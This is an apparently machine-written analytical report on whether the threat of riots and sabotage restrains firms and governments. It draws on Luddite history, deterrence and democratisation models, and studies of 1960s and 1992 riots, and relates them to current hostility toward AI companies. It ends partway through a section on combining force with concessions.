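# Does the Threat of Popular Unrest Restrain Powerful Technology Firms?

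## What a latent threat of unrest is and how its effect can be detected

A latent threat of unrest is collective disorder that has not happened but that people in power think could happen. Unrest here means disorder outside lawful channels: riots, sabotage, arson, or the forcible occupation of a building or site. English workers attacked textile machines in the 1810s and threshing machines in 1830, and current hostility towards companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in what such unrest achieves. The question is whether fear of unrest changes what firms and governments do with a technology, even when none is under way.

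There are roughly three answers to whether the threat of unrest restrains the powerful. Some people think it does, because an owner or a minister who can picture a riot will make concessions to avoid one. Others expect frightened owners and ministers to respond with troops, guards and harsher laws while the disputed technology goes ahead as planned. Still others think that lawful organised pressure, through unions, votes, courts and boycotts, brings about the changes that riots are credited with. None of these views is about whether unrest is justified. Riots and their suppression kill and injure people whichever view is right.

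### Threats, riots and lawful pressure

An owner facing a crowd knows roughly who is angry, how many have come and what they want, while an owner who only fears a crowd has to guess. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) separates general deterrence, which keeps a state from making a challenge at all, from immediate deterrence, in which a defender tries to stop a challenger who has already issued demands or moved troops. Applied to machines, general deterrence occurs when an owner never orders one because of what the neighbours might do, and immediate deterrence occurs when a crowd tells an owner to remove one already installed. Fearon argues that evidence about immediate deterrence can badly mislead about general deterrence, which matters here because riots leave far more evidence than owners' worries about them.

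This report also separates lawful pressure from the threat of unrest. ACLED (2023), a project that collects data on political disorder, counts a demonstration as a protest if the participants are not violent, and as a riot if they destroy property or attack people. Strikes, boycotts, lawsuits and elections count here as lawful pressure, even though any of them can cost a firm far more than broken windows. Ritter and Conrad's *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* uses a broader definition of dissent that includes riots, strikes, boycotts and peaceful protest, since all of these burden a government. That definition suits their subject, state repression, but grouping strikes with riots here would make it impossible to tell which of them changed an employer's behavior.

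Peaceful protest and a latent threat of unrest can overlap in practice. A peaceful march carries a latent threat if an owner fears what it might turn into, whether or not the marchers intend one.

### What a threatened firm or government can do

Discipline here means a change in what a firm or government does, made to avoid a penalty it fears. Only a change in the disputed conduct counts, and a frightened decision-maker has plenty of other options:

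- Concede, by giving protesters some of what they want, such as higher pay, a withdrawn machine or a new law. This is discipline where it touches the thing in dispute.
- Repress, with troops, police, courts or harsher penalties. Only a state can do this, though firms can ask for it.
- Harden, with guards, walls or secrecy. The machine keeps running.
- Relocate, which is really a kind of hardening. The machine runs in another town.
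- Wait, by putting off the disputed step, as English farmers may have done with threshing machines after 1830. This is discipline for as long as the delay lasts. Carrying on and hoping for the best is not.
- Change only the message, with better publicity or a gift to charity.

A company that drops a project after protest may not be showing restraint overall. In *Trouble in Store*, Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010) studied Wal-Mart's proposals for new stores between 1998 and 2007 and concluded that the company used them as an inexpensive way to test for protest. It often withdrew if protest came, though it was more likely to continue where it expected a store to be particularly profitable. A withdrawal is a real change for the town, but it does not show that Wal-Mart built fewer stores overall.

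Publicity raises the same problem. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined how boycotted firms defend their public image with claims about their good works. Their sample was 221 publicly traded firms that faced boycotts between 1990 and 2005, and according to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, large firms with strong reputations generally raised their charitable giving by up to 30 percent. Those firms did respond to a threat, but giving more to charity need not mean dropping the practice that provoked the boycott. (Both studies concern mostly lawful protest. They show the range of responses, and tell us little about fear of riots.)

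Joseph Luders, who studied the US civil rights movement, proposed that targets weigh both how much the disruption harms them and how much they would lose by giving in. In Turner and De Fazio's summary in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, a target gives in if the disruption does it serious harm and it would lose little by conceding. It resists if the disruption is mild and it would lose a lot by conceding. If both losses are large, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression, and if both are small, it follows local custom.

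Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, put a version of this choice into a formula. Their rulers can extend the vote, repress, or run the risk of a revolution. Extending the vote beats repression when

σ > [y(A) − y(D)] / (1 − β)

where σ is the cost of repression to each member of the elite, y(A) and y(D) are what a member enjoys per period under autocracy and under democracy, and β is the weight that a member puts on the next period relative to this one. The right-hand side is the whole future loss from sharing power. If the loss is 2 a year and β is 0.9, it adds up to 20, and the elite prefers concession only if repression would cost more than 20. So fear alone does not settle the response. A badly frightened elite with cheap, reliable troops will use the troops.

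People also don't always respond to unrest by weighing the harm of conceding against the harm of resisting. Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's scheme against events in Northern Ireland in 1968, when William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced both civil rights marches and loyalist supporters. Either choice could do him serious harm, so under the scheme he should have wavered. Instead, he resisted throughout and lost his post for it. Turner and De Fazio attribute his resistance to ideology and emotion. An owner with strong commitments may likewise be unmoved by a threat that would sway someone who weighed only the consequences.

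### Why quiet is hard to read

If a threat of unrest works perfectly, the owner never buys the machine and nobody riots. A historian later finds an uneventful year, which would look the same if nobody had been angry in the first place.

Aidt and Jensen build on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They note that revolutions never happen in the original model, because everyone knows how serious the threat of revolution is and rulers always head it off. Revolutions occur in Aidt and Jensen's version only because nobody can observe the threat directly. Taken literally, the original model predicts that the strongest threats leave no riots to study.

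People may also stay quiet because they are afraid. Ritter and Conrad note that governments use curfews, surveillance and arrests of leaders to stop protest before it starts, and that people who expect a beating may stay at home even without these measures. They tested the idea using rainfall, which keeps protesters indoors but, they argue, does not otherwise affect whether a government represses. In data from African provinces for 1990–2012 and US states for 1974–1995, they found that protest led to more repression only where governments were not expected to repress in advance. Elsewhere they could not detect the link, presumably because the government had already acted.

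The riots that do happen are also an unrepresentative sample. Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems* describes a similar problem with economic sanctions, the most effective of which never appear in the record because the target gives in before they are imposed. Fearon shows how selection can distort estimates of how often threats work. Two pairs of scholars had counted how often threats stopped an attack on a third country. Huth and Russett found 34 successes in 58 crises, while Lebow and Stein accepted only 10 of the cases as genuine and found at most two successes. Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein threw out the crises where threats were not very believable, and so kept the ones where a challenger had pressed on against a believable threat. Such challengers are unusually determined and hard to deter.

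A mill owner who installs a machine in a district where workers are known for breaking them probably needs it badly or doesn't scare easily. A study of riots at these mills would find owners who were hard to deter, and might conclude that threats are useless because it missed the owners who were too worried to buy a machine.

Studies of actual riots measure latent threats only indirectly. Aidt, Leon and colleagues name two obstacles in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. The threat is hard to quantify, and if researchers use visible protest as a stand-in, something else, such as a bad harvest, may have caused both the protest and the reform. They also quote the economist Roger Congleton's objection that in no country did a large revolt precede every liberal reform, and that in most countries some large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.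 The second point is the stronger objection. The first is weaker than it looks, because a theory about threats expects some reforms without revolts. But if researchers can count every quiet year as a success for the threat, their theory can never be proved wrong.

### Four tests

A claim about latent threats needs some way to fail. Four tests provide one, and each has known weaknesses.

The timing test is whether conduct changed after the danger rose. The clearest demonstration comes from airlines, where the danger is a competitor. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2005) examines 704 routes where Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, had begun to operate at both end airports but was not yet flying between them. Southwest's chance of starting such a route was 18.5 percent a quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one of the two airports.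 By the time this threat was in place, the established airlines' fares had already fallen 17 percent, more than half of the eventual 29 percent drop after Southwest began flying the route.

Later work only partly supports this result. Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the exercise with data for 1999–2022 and found early fare cuts about half as large. They were no longer statistically significant once he accounted for correlation over time in each airline's fares on a given route. He also noticed that fares in the older study had been falling for two years before the date used as the start of the threat. Insiders may have heard early, as Goolsbee and Syverson believe, or fares on those routes may have been dropping anyway. Lawford also found that airlines added seats well before the threat was established, which a researcher looking only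 at prices would have missed. The start of a threat is surely harder to date for riots, because nobody announces a riot months ahead as airlines do with new routes.

The exposure test compares threatened places with similar places that faced no threat, to see whether the threatened ones changed more. Goolsbee and Syverson could check that fares did not fall on routes to nearby airports that Southwest was not threatening. Aidt and Jensen compared countries, using revolutions abroad as a measure of danger at home. They found that between 1820 and 1938, one more revolution somewhere in Europe went with a 75 percent rise in the odds of a voting reform in neighbouring countries. The method is attractive because domestic politics did not cause the foreign revolution. But their causal reading assumes that the revolution abroad worked only through fear, and news of it can also persuade people.

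In the records test, researchers check whether private documents give fear as the reason. It is the only one of the four tests that examines motive directly, and scholars disagree about how far to trust it. This was part of the dispute Fearon describes. Lebow and Stein wanted to use documents to establish what leaders intended, while Huth and Russett preferred observable behaviour because they saw no consistent rules for interpreting the documents. Craig's case shows why private papers are still useful. His government presented restrictions on civil rights marches as a matter of public order, but a senior policeman reminded him in a letter that the police had not advised a ban, and that he had answered their advice by producing letters from loyalist groups threatening retaliation.

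The lapse test is whether restraint ended when the danger passed, and it must be applied carefully because some concessions are harder to reverse than others. The best illustration is *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022), a rare study that comes close to using all four tests. It covers social reform after the Russian Revolution of 1917, mainly in Norway. Norway's parliament voted down an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915 but passed one in 1919, when fear of revolution was high. Countries whose labour groups had been invited to the Communist International, Moscow's organisation for spreading revolution, went on to cut working hours by more than countries whose groups had not. Norwegian politicians were open about their reasons. *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, also by Rasmussen and Knutsen, quotes the Conservative Fredrik Stang saying that the choice was "between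 electoral reform or revolution and civil war". Rasmussen and Knutsen report that when the fear faded in 1923 and 1924, the laws already in force survived, but reforms that parliament had promised and not passed never came into force.

When a government shelves a promise after a scare has passed, that is fairly good evidence that fear prompted the promise, but a law that stays in force afterward is not evidence against fear as a motive. The two researchers chose Norway partly because they could access the sources and partly because they expected fear of revolution to be high there, so the case shows that such fear can influence a government, but not how often it does.

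### A mill owner who waits

An invented example shows what each test can rule out. In January, the owner of a cloth mill gets a quote for a machine that would replace twenty workers, and she tells the maker to expect an order. In March, a rumour spreads that men in the next valley plan to break machines. Nobody breaks any machines. The owner does not order hers that spring, but buys it two years later.

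The timing of her decision helps show whether the rumour caused it. If she had already dropped the plan to buy the machine in February, before the rumour arrived in March, the rumour cannot be the cause, and the likely reason is that the machine was never worth the price. If she dropped the plan in April, price looks like a poor explanation, but something else that happened in March, such as a slump in the cloth trade, may have caused her decision instead of the rumour.

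Suppose a mill owner hears a rumour of riots during a slump and puts off buying machines. To find out why, we can compare her with owners in a distant county who sell the same cloth, pay similar wages and never heard the rumour. If they also put off buying, the slump is probably the reason. If they bought machines, the cause is local, which rules out the state of the market and the price of machines. This doesn't yet show that she feared riots, because her valley may also have the best organised weavers, and she may have been afraid of a strike.

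Her letters could help distinguish the two. If she writes to her brother that she will wait until the talk of machine-breaking dies down, that is good evidence that she is waiting because she fears unrest, and not because she fears a strike, has qualms about the twenty workers or hopes that next year's model will be better. A letter asking the magistrate for soldiers is weaker evidence, because she has a reason to exaggerate the danger when she asks for help.

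If the owner buys the machines within weeks of the rumour dying out, she had not changed her mind about them, and the restraint lasted about as long as the danger did. But if the cloth trade recovered in the same month, the timing of her purchase proves very little, and we would have to check when owners in the distant county started buying.

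## The case that fear of unrest restrains the powerful

English weavers and miners were attacking their employers' property, and sometimes winning, long before the Luddites of the 1810s. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called this "collective bargaining by riot" and used it to argue against the common picture of machine-breaking as a blind and hopeless reaction to progress. In most of these early disputes, the workers wanted better pay, or no cut in pay, and did not object to machines as such. They damaged whatever would hurt their employer most to lose, such as looms, wool, finished cloth or barns. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, takes a similar view of the protests between 1811 and 1830, which he thinks were mostly about the effects of machines on labour and society.

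### Why wrecking suited workers without unions

A strike fails if enough people keep working. Eighteenth-century textile workers often worked at home, alone or in small groups, across many villages. They had no strike fund, so some would soon be hungry enough to accept the employer's terms, and nobody could keep watch on every cottage. Breaking the equipment avoided both problems. Once rioters had wrecked a coal pit's winding gear, the machinery that hauls loads up the shaft, nobody could work the pit, whether or not they supported the dispute.

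Hobsbawm's best evidence comes from an official who opposed the knitters, the town clerk of Nottingham, who reported in 1814 on a strike by stocking knitters against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the firm's men owned their frames, so they could hurt it simply by refusing to work. Most other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought that destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those firms. So the knitters used an ordinary strike where it was enough.

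Hobsbawm thinks wrecking worked best when workers needed to apply pressure in bursts, as when an employer suddenly cut wages or when miners' annual contracts all came up for renewal at the same time. It was much less useful to a trade that had to keep newcomers out all year round.

Some of these workers won a good deal:

- In 1726–7, weavers in the west of England broke into the houses of masters and strikebreakers, spoiled wool and cut up cloth in the looms. The government in London regretted that local employers had provoked the men by arresting rioters, and it encouraged a petition. Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted, in return for a perfunctory apology.
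- In the 1740s, Northumberland miners burned machinery at the pit-head during riots that won them a sizeable pay rise.
- In 1765, miners smashed machines and set coal alight, and won the freedom to choose a new employer when their annual contract ended.

Hobsbawm writes that the recorded disputes of miners, sailors and keelmen (who carried coal by boat) in the north-east ended "as often as not" in victory or an acceptable compromise, but he gives no count. He also judges success by a low standard, since he thinks workers without scarce skills did well if they kept their wages from falling. Some of the harm from these disputes fell on strikebreakers, who were also poor.

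### The threat held in reserve

Hobsbawm also argues that the possibility of a riot protected workers between riots. Employers hesitated to push too hard because they could lose their equipment as well as a few weeks' profit. In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether mine owners on the Tyne and Wear could cut wages without endangering the peace of the district or the mines themselves, and he thought they could not. In Spitalfields, a silk-weaving district of London, a surprising number of masters wanted to keep the laws that regulated weavers' pay because, they said, under them "the district lived in a state of quietude and repose".

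This is decent evidence because the people making the decisions gave fear of disorder as a reason. It would be stronger if they had said so in private. A colliery manager has an obvious interest in telling Parliament that his costs can't come down, and a silk master may have liked a rule that stopped his rivals from undercutting him.

The evidence that fear kept machines out is weaker. Hobsbawm says only that fear of the Norwich weavers "is supposed to have" prevented employers from introducing machines there. But he thinks the shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished cloth by hand, certainly delayed mechanisation when they burned barns and hayricks and attacked mills in 1802. A petition of 1816 reported that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames, the machines that did the shearmen's work, during the war, but that their number was now growing every day. The threat seems to have deterred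 employers for about a decade and then stopped working. However, according to the petition, the change came with the end of the war, which must have altered the cloth trade in many other ways.

Hobsbawm also points out that many employers did not want the machines either. A new machine tied up a lot of capital and was rarely profitable at first, and small masters thought it would give their larger rivals an advantage. In Rossendale, in Lancashire, merchants and woollen manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed any. Hobsbawm concedes that nobody can tell how much of a delay in adopting machines was due to the workers and how much to their employers' reluctance.

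### Why a passing threat might win a lasting change

An employer who raises wages during a riot can cut them again once the district is calm. The workers know this, so they put little trust in his promise to keep paying the higher wages, even if he means it at the time. Economists call it a commitment problem when a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later gain by breaking it.

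Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use the commitment problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. The elites feared revolution, they argue, and no smaller offer would have been believable. The idea has been influential in economics. They shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the award, traced the persistence of inefficient institutions to the same problem. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) describes the threat of revolution as perhaps the leading explanation for the spread of secure property rights beyond economic elites.

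The model has two players, a rich elite who hold power and a poor majority who do not. Each period runs as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether this is a period in which the poor could gain by revolting. The chance that it is one is q.
2. The elite decide whether to give the poor the vote. If they refuse, they decide how much to tax themselves for the benefit of the poor.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and costs the elite everything, but it also destroys part of the economy, so the poor will accept a good enough offer instead.

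In a quiet period the elite pay the poor nothing, because the poor can do nothing about it. The poor foresee this, so when the elite offer them money in a threatening period, the poor count only that payment and those they expect in later threatening periods. If the total is worth more to them than a revolt, the elite pay and stay in power. Otherwise, the elite have to extend the vote, and the poor majority then sets taxes in every period, including the quiet ones.

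### A simplified example

The numbers here are invented, and the sums are much simpler than those in the paper. Suppose that in a threatening period the most the elite can hand over is 10, and that the poor value each period at 0.9 times the one before it. A payment of 10 in every later period would be worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. But the elite will pay only in threatening periods, so the poor multiply that 90 by q. Starting from a threatening period, the elite's favours are worth

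10 + 90q = 10 × (1 + 9q)

This comes to 19 if threats are rare (q = 0.1) and 55 if they are common (q = 0.5). A permanent transfer, which the elite cannot stop, is worth 100 in either case.

Suppose a revolt is worth 40 to the poor. When threats are common, the favours are worth 55, which is enough to prevent a revolt, and the elite prefer granting them to giving up 100. When threats are rare, the favours are worth only 19, so the poor would revolt unless the elite offered the permanent transfer. The elite's choice changes at q = 1/3, where the favours are worth exactly 40.

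In the model, the elite cannot simply pay more when threats are rare. A payment of about 21 in each threatening period would be enough, but the paper caps taxes because people who face very high taxes move their capital into home production, which the state cannot tax. The elite also cannot offer a permanent transfer worth exactly 40. A poor majority that has the vote will set the highest tax it can, and a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does not commit the elite to any transfer.

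Inequality also matters, because the poor gain more from a revolt when the rich have more wealth to take. If a revolt is worth 60 to the poor instead of 40, favours worth 55 are no longer enough to prevent it, even when threats are common.

### Why a rarer threat can win more

A group that can often threaten its rulers may get only repeated concessions, while a group that can seldom do so may get a permanent share of power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result "perhaps paradoxical", since one would expect the stronger movement to win more. But a group that may not get another chance for twenty years would be foolish to settle for a single concession, whereas one that is nearly always dangerous can count on getting the next.

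They suggest that this may explain why Germany built a welfare state in the late nineteenth century without becoming a democracy, even though it had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. The explanation fits these cases well, but the comparison involves very few countries, and Germany is hard to classify because men over 25 could vote there after 1870, though landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. Perhaps the German elite were simply better at holding on to power.

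Their examples from Asia show that a frightened elite can redistribute wealth instead of democratizing. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its own between 1949 and 1953, with communist China close by. Ch'en Ch'eng, Taiwan's governor at the time, explained that the authorities feared the Communists would exploit unrest in the villages. Both countries stayed fairly equal and did not become democracies until much later. In an extended version of the model, early redistribution can make the poor well enough off to build up wealth, which keeps later threats manageable.

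Revolutions in other countries may also frighten rulers. Aidt and colleagues point to Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

### What the argument assumes

The model treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nobody would leave the risks of revolution to others, because the winners could deny a share of the gains to anyone who didn't take part. They admit that people might still hold back because they expect everyone else to, but they set that problem aside. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck test the theory on Britain's 1832 Reform Act. They treat riots as a signal to the elite that protesters have overcome this problem for the time being.

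The elite in the model also have no army. They can pay, share power or lose everything, whereas Aidt and Jensen's rulers could also repress. Hobsbawm's history suggests that the option of repression matters a great deal. The weavers of 1726–7 faced a government willing to mediate, but he describes a very different attitude at the Home Office from the 1790s on, as the state increasingly sided with the manufacturers. The same threat may have been much less effective by then.

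Everyone in the model also knows how great the threat of revolt is, an assumption that Aidt and Jensen dropped. Real elites may miss a threat and face a revolt, imagine one and make needless concessions, or send soldiers against people who were never going to riot.

Finally, the model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. But France, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), by the same two economists, allows for coups, which elites have reason to mount because democracy redistributes more. It also suggests that threats are most likely in recessions, when the poor give up less by taking to the streets.

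The theory is about states and does not apply neatly to companies. A bonus or a delay in introducing a machine is a temporary concession. The closest equivalent to the vote is probably a union agreement or a law that the company cannot cancel by itself. Goedecke's *Blood in the datacenter*, which draws on several histories of the Luddites, mentions stocking merchants who were so worried by the unrest that they paid their workers bonuses in advance. These workers gained money from the latent threat without anyone smashing the merchants' machines, but the machines kept running.

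### Brian Merchant's version

The American technology journalist Brian Merchant is probably the best-known writer now defending the Luddites. In his 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*, he argues that their real enemy was the factory system and the power it gave owners over workers. Surkiewicz, in *Blood in the Machine/The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech*, quotes Merchant's claim that the Luddites blamed their exploitation on the factory owners, not the machines, and that this made them "so popular, supported, and feared" for a time.

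Merchant presents the Luddites' use of force as a last resort. In 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, an interview about the book, he says the state had banned unions, Parliament had rejected the workers' appeals and scrapped the old rules of the trade, and employers had refused to bargain. The Luddites then sent owners written warnings and raided those who kept their machines. He acknowledges that they did not win, and he describes the killing of a mill owner as an assassination "in cold blood" that lost them public support.

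Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026) says that efforts at reform gathered strength from the Luddite years and that some former Luddites later helped to overturn the ban on collective bargaining. This may well be right, but it differs from Hobsbawm's argument because workers who learn to organise can change an employer's conduct without anyone fearing a riot.

Merchant's advice for the present relies even less on fear. He wants workers to have a real say in how employers use AI, and he thinks this starts with rebuilding unions and winning contracts that require notice before AI affects people's jobs. In Truthout's *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, he says the public sides with people who have sabotaged surveillance cameras. But his example of a movement that is winning is the opposition to data centres, which he says has stopped about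 30 percent of the projects that met sustained opposition. He describes these opponents turning up at protests and city council meetings.

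## The case that threats bring repression and self-protection

When the shearmen of Wiltshire attacked mills in 1802, the law was partly on their side, because a statute of 1551 banned the gig mill. Parliament repealed the ban in 1809. A government mainly worried about keeping the shearmen quiet would presumably have left the ban in place. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the repeal was typical of how the British state had come to treat people who resisted machines.

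### A government on the side of the machines

Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, argues that Britain faced plenty of resistance to new technology during the Industrial Revolution. Its advantage, he thinks, was a government "consistently and vigorously siding with the 'party' for innovation". In 1812 the government did this by deploying troops and making it a capital crime to break textile frames.

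Mokyr won half of the 2025 economics prize for his wider work on how growth became continuous. Much of that work concerns science, but he also argues that a society has to allow change (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025). He considers Parliament important and thinks it was relatively open to inventions that threatened established interests (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, explains why the losers from a new technique turn to politics or violence in the first place. Someone who likes the technique can buy it, but someone who hates it can only refuse to buy, and that doesn't stop anyone else. So the losers try to take the decision away from the market. Mokyr writes a society's way of deciding as

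G = aG_M + βG_D + (1 − a − β)G_V

where G_M is what firms would choose on profit alone, G_D is the decision of some smaller body and G_V is the result of a popular vote. The weights can be read as shares of cases. If a is 0.8 and β is 0.15, then out of every 100 new techniques the market settles 80, the smaller body 15 and the voters 5. The smaller body might be a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, but Mokyr's list also includes "a violent mob". In these terms machine-breakers are trying to lower a, and a government that sends soldiers to guard a mill is raising it again.

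In principle the winners could compensate the losers, since a technique that raises total income produces enough to cover their losses. Mokyr thinks this rarely happens directly. Compensation, unlike sending soldiers, requires someone to work out who lost and how much. People who expect it may also do less to limit their losses, and each winner would rather let the others pay. Mokyr suggests that modern welfare and farm support are partly a late version of such payments.

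Mokyr's best British example of failed resistance is the handloom weavers. The power loom threatened them about as seriously as any invention has threatened anyone, and their riots in the 1820s did not slow its spread. But Mokyr also calls arson and other violence "highly effective means to combat innovation". French paper workers used sabotage and arson for much of the eighteenth century to hold back a machine that pulped rags. In 1789 a crowd in Saint-Étienne destroyed the workshop of a manufacturer who had shown an interest in mass-producing flatware. Mokyr thinks England's Swing rioters also slowed the spread of threshing machines, under the same government that he credits with backing innovators.

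Mokyr's history suggests that threats work badly against a determined state and better where the state is weak or divided, which is a narrower claim than that threats fail. Even this is hard to establish, because Mokyr admits that the greater success of French resistance is hard to measure, and France differed from Britain in many other ways.

Workers could also suffer when their resistance succeeded. Mokyr says that the industry declined in the west of England, where resistance was well organised. Keeping machines out of one district does little to restrain an industry if the trade ends up in another.

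### What a frightened firm would rather buy

A firm can also protect itself, as AI companies have done by spending more on security. Whether it should make a concession as well depends on what each option costs and how much harm it prevents.

For example, a firm might see a 5 percent chance of unrest in the coming year that would cost it 100 million, an expected loss of 5 million. Guards would cost 1 million and halve the damage, saving an expected 2.5 million. A concession to the protesters would cost 8 million and cut the chance of unrest to 1 percent, saving an expected 4 million. Only the guards save more than they cost, so the firm would hire them and concede nothing, even though the concession would prevent more harm.

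The table gives the total expected cost of each choice, in millions, and adds a case in which unrest would cost 500 million.

| Choice | Unrest would cost 100 | Unrest would cost 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Guards only | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 12.5 = 13.5 |
| Concession only | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Guards and concession | 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 | 9 + 2.5 = 11.5 |

With 500 million at stake, the guards still save the firm more than they cost. Once they are in place, the concession saves a further 10 million and costs 8 million, so the firm pays for both.

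Guards also make the firm less likely to concede. Without them, the concession would be worth making once unrest threatened to cost the firm more than 200 million. Guards halve the damage that the concession could prevent, which raises that threshold to 400 million. A firm facing a loss of 300 million would therefore concede if it had no way to protect itself, but would only hire guards if it could.

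These sums include only the firm's own losses, so they leave out injuries to protesters, guards and passers-by unless the firm has to pay compensation or loses business. They also assume a 5 percent chance of unrest, but no firm really knows the true figure. That uncertainty probably favours hiring guards over making concessions, because guards also protect against ordinary thieves, while a concession helps only with the people it satisfies.

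But guards may make people angrier. In the 100 million case, if their presence raised the chance of unrest from 5 percent to above 8 percent, the firm would have done better to hire nobody.

### Riots and the vote in the 1960s

Backlash, a loss of public support for a cause because of how its supporters act, makes repression less risky for a government. In Aidt and Jensen's formula, rulers share power only if repression would do them enough harm. A minister whose voters are demanding order may suffer no political harm from sending in the police, and might even gain votes.

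The political scientist Omar Wasow looked for backlash in his 2020 study of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He used the Democratic share of the presidential vote as a rough measure of support for black Americans' interests, since the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. He mainly tested whether a county's vote in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 elections changed when a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. Comparing each county with itself removes the influence of anything about it that stays the same. To isolate white voters as far as possible, he also looked separately at counties at least 90 percent white.

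In those counties, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests where the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and the statistical model.

Riots don't break out at random, though, and they may have been more common near places where white voters were already leaving the Democrats. Wasow addressed this by using rainfall, as Ritter and Conrad had, because rain keeps protesters indoors. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests followed that month, nearly all within a week. From each area's rainfall that week, Wasow estimated that the riots reduced the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly white counties. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when riots were few, had no detectable effect on the vote, which supports his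 method. His simpler comparisons of the same riots gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The Republican Richard Nixon won the 1968 election against Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter of civil rights law. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, moving about two percentage points from Nixon to Humphrey in each affected county. Humphrey won about 75 percent of the simulations, most often by gaining Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio. That figure rests on the strong assumption that nothing else about the campaign would have changed, even though King would still have been alive.

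The riots probably influenced voters through newspapers, since few voters saw any protest in person. Wasow found that reports on nonviolent protests used words such as "march" and "civil rights", even when the police had attacked the protesters. Reports on violent protests were more likely to be about police, shooting and looting, even when the police had held back.

### Los Angeles in 1992

Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that a riot could win votes for the rioters' cause. The Los Angeles riot began on 29 April 1992, after a jury acquitted four white police officers filmed beating Rodney King, a black man. It killed 54 people, injured more than 2,300 and caused over a billion dollars in damage. About a month later, Californians voted on whether to fund public schools and, separately, universities.

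Voters had voted on a similar pair of questions in June 1990. Enos and his colleagues reasoned that voters would connect public schools, but not universities, with the rioters' demands, because most of the city's pupils were not white. So they took the change in support for school funding between the two elections and subtracted the change in support for university funding. In the area around the riot, support for schools rose by 4.9 percentage points on this measure. They estimated the rise at 7.3 points among black voters and 2.8 among white voters.

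The three researchers did not have data from enough earlier elections to check whether support for schools was already rising. Their main defence, in The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018), is that support rose most in the parts of Los Angeles closest to the riot and did not rise in the rest of California. Television had shown the beating and reported the trial statewide, so neither explains a local change well.

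New voters seem to account for much of it. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people registered to vote in the area, compared with about 3,600 in a typical week earlier that year. A survey under way at the time found no change in black residents' support for education spending, which suggests the riot brought sympathetic people to the polls more than it changed minds.

This counts against the view that threats only bring repression, but it gives little support to the view that fear restrains the powerful. Some white voters may have backed school funding to prevent another riot, as Enos and his colleagues suggest, but their data cannot separate that motive from sympathy. A politician who responds to thousands of new voters is also responding to lawful pressure, even if a riot made them register.

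### How both findings could be right

Wasow and the Los Angeles researchers measured different things. Wasow's clearest results concern white voters' choice of president, and many of those voters lived dozens of miles from any riot. The Los Angeles researchers studied how black and white voters within about 20 miles of the riot voted on school spending. A riot could easily win support among people who live nearby and share the rioters' grievances, while losing it among people who only read about the violence.

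The settings were also very different. Wasow's data include more than 750 violent protests over several years, and Enos and his colleagues suggest that one riot may attract sympathy where a long series provokes a backlash. Enos also told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be careful about applying lessons from the 1960s to the present, because racial tension was close to its twentieth-century peak then and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

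Timing may matter too. The Los Angeles vote came within weeks of the riot, while the 1968 election came seven months after King's death and gave politicians a whole campaign to talk about law and order. But the effect in Los Angeles lasted. People who registered right after the riot were still voting in 2004 about as regularly as those who registered right before it.

Neither study is about a technology or a firm. If their findings apply to technology firms at all, much probably depends on how many voters see the people breaking machines as people like themselves.

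### Force and concessions together

Those who think fear restrains the powerful can reply that repression is expensive, since a government has to pay and house its troops, and that it may not end the dispute. Arrests can enlarge a crowd instead of dispersing it. The government itself believed that arrests had provoked the west of England weavers who won so much in 1726–7.

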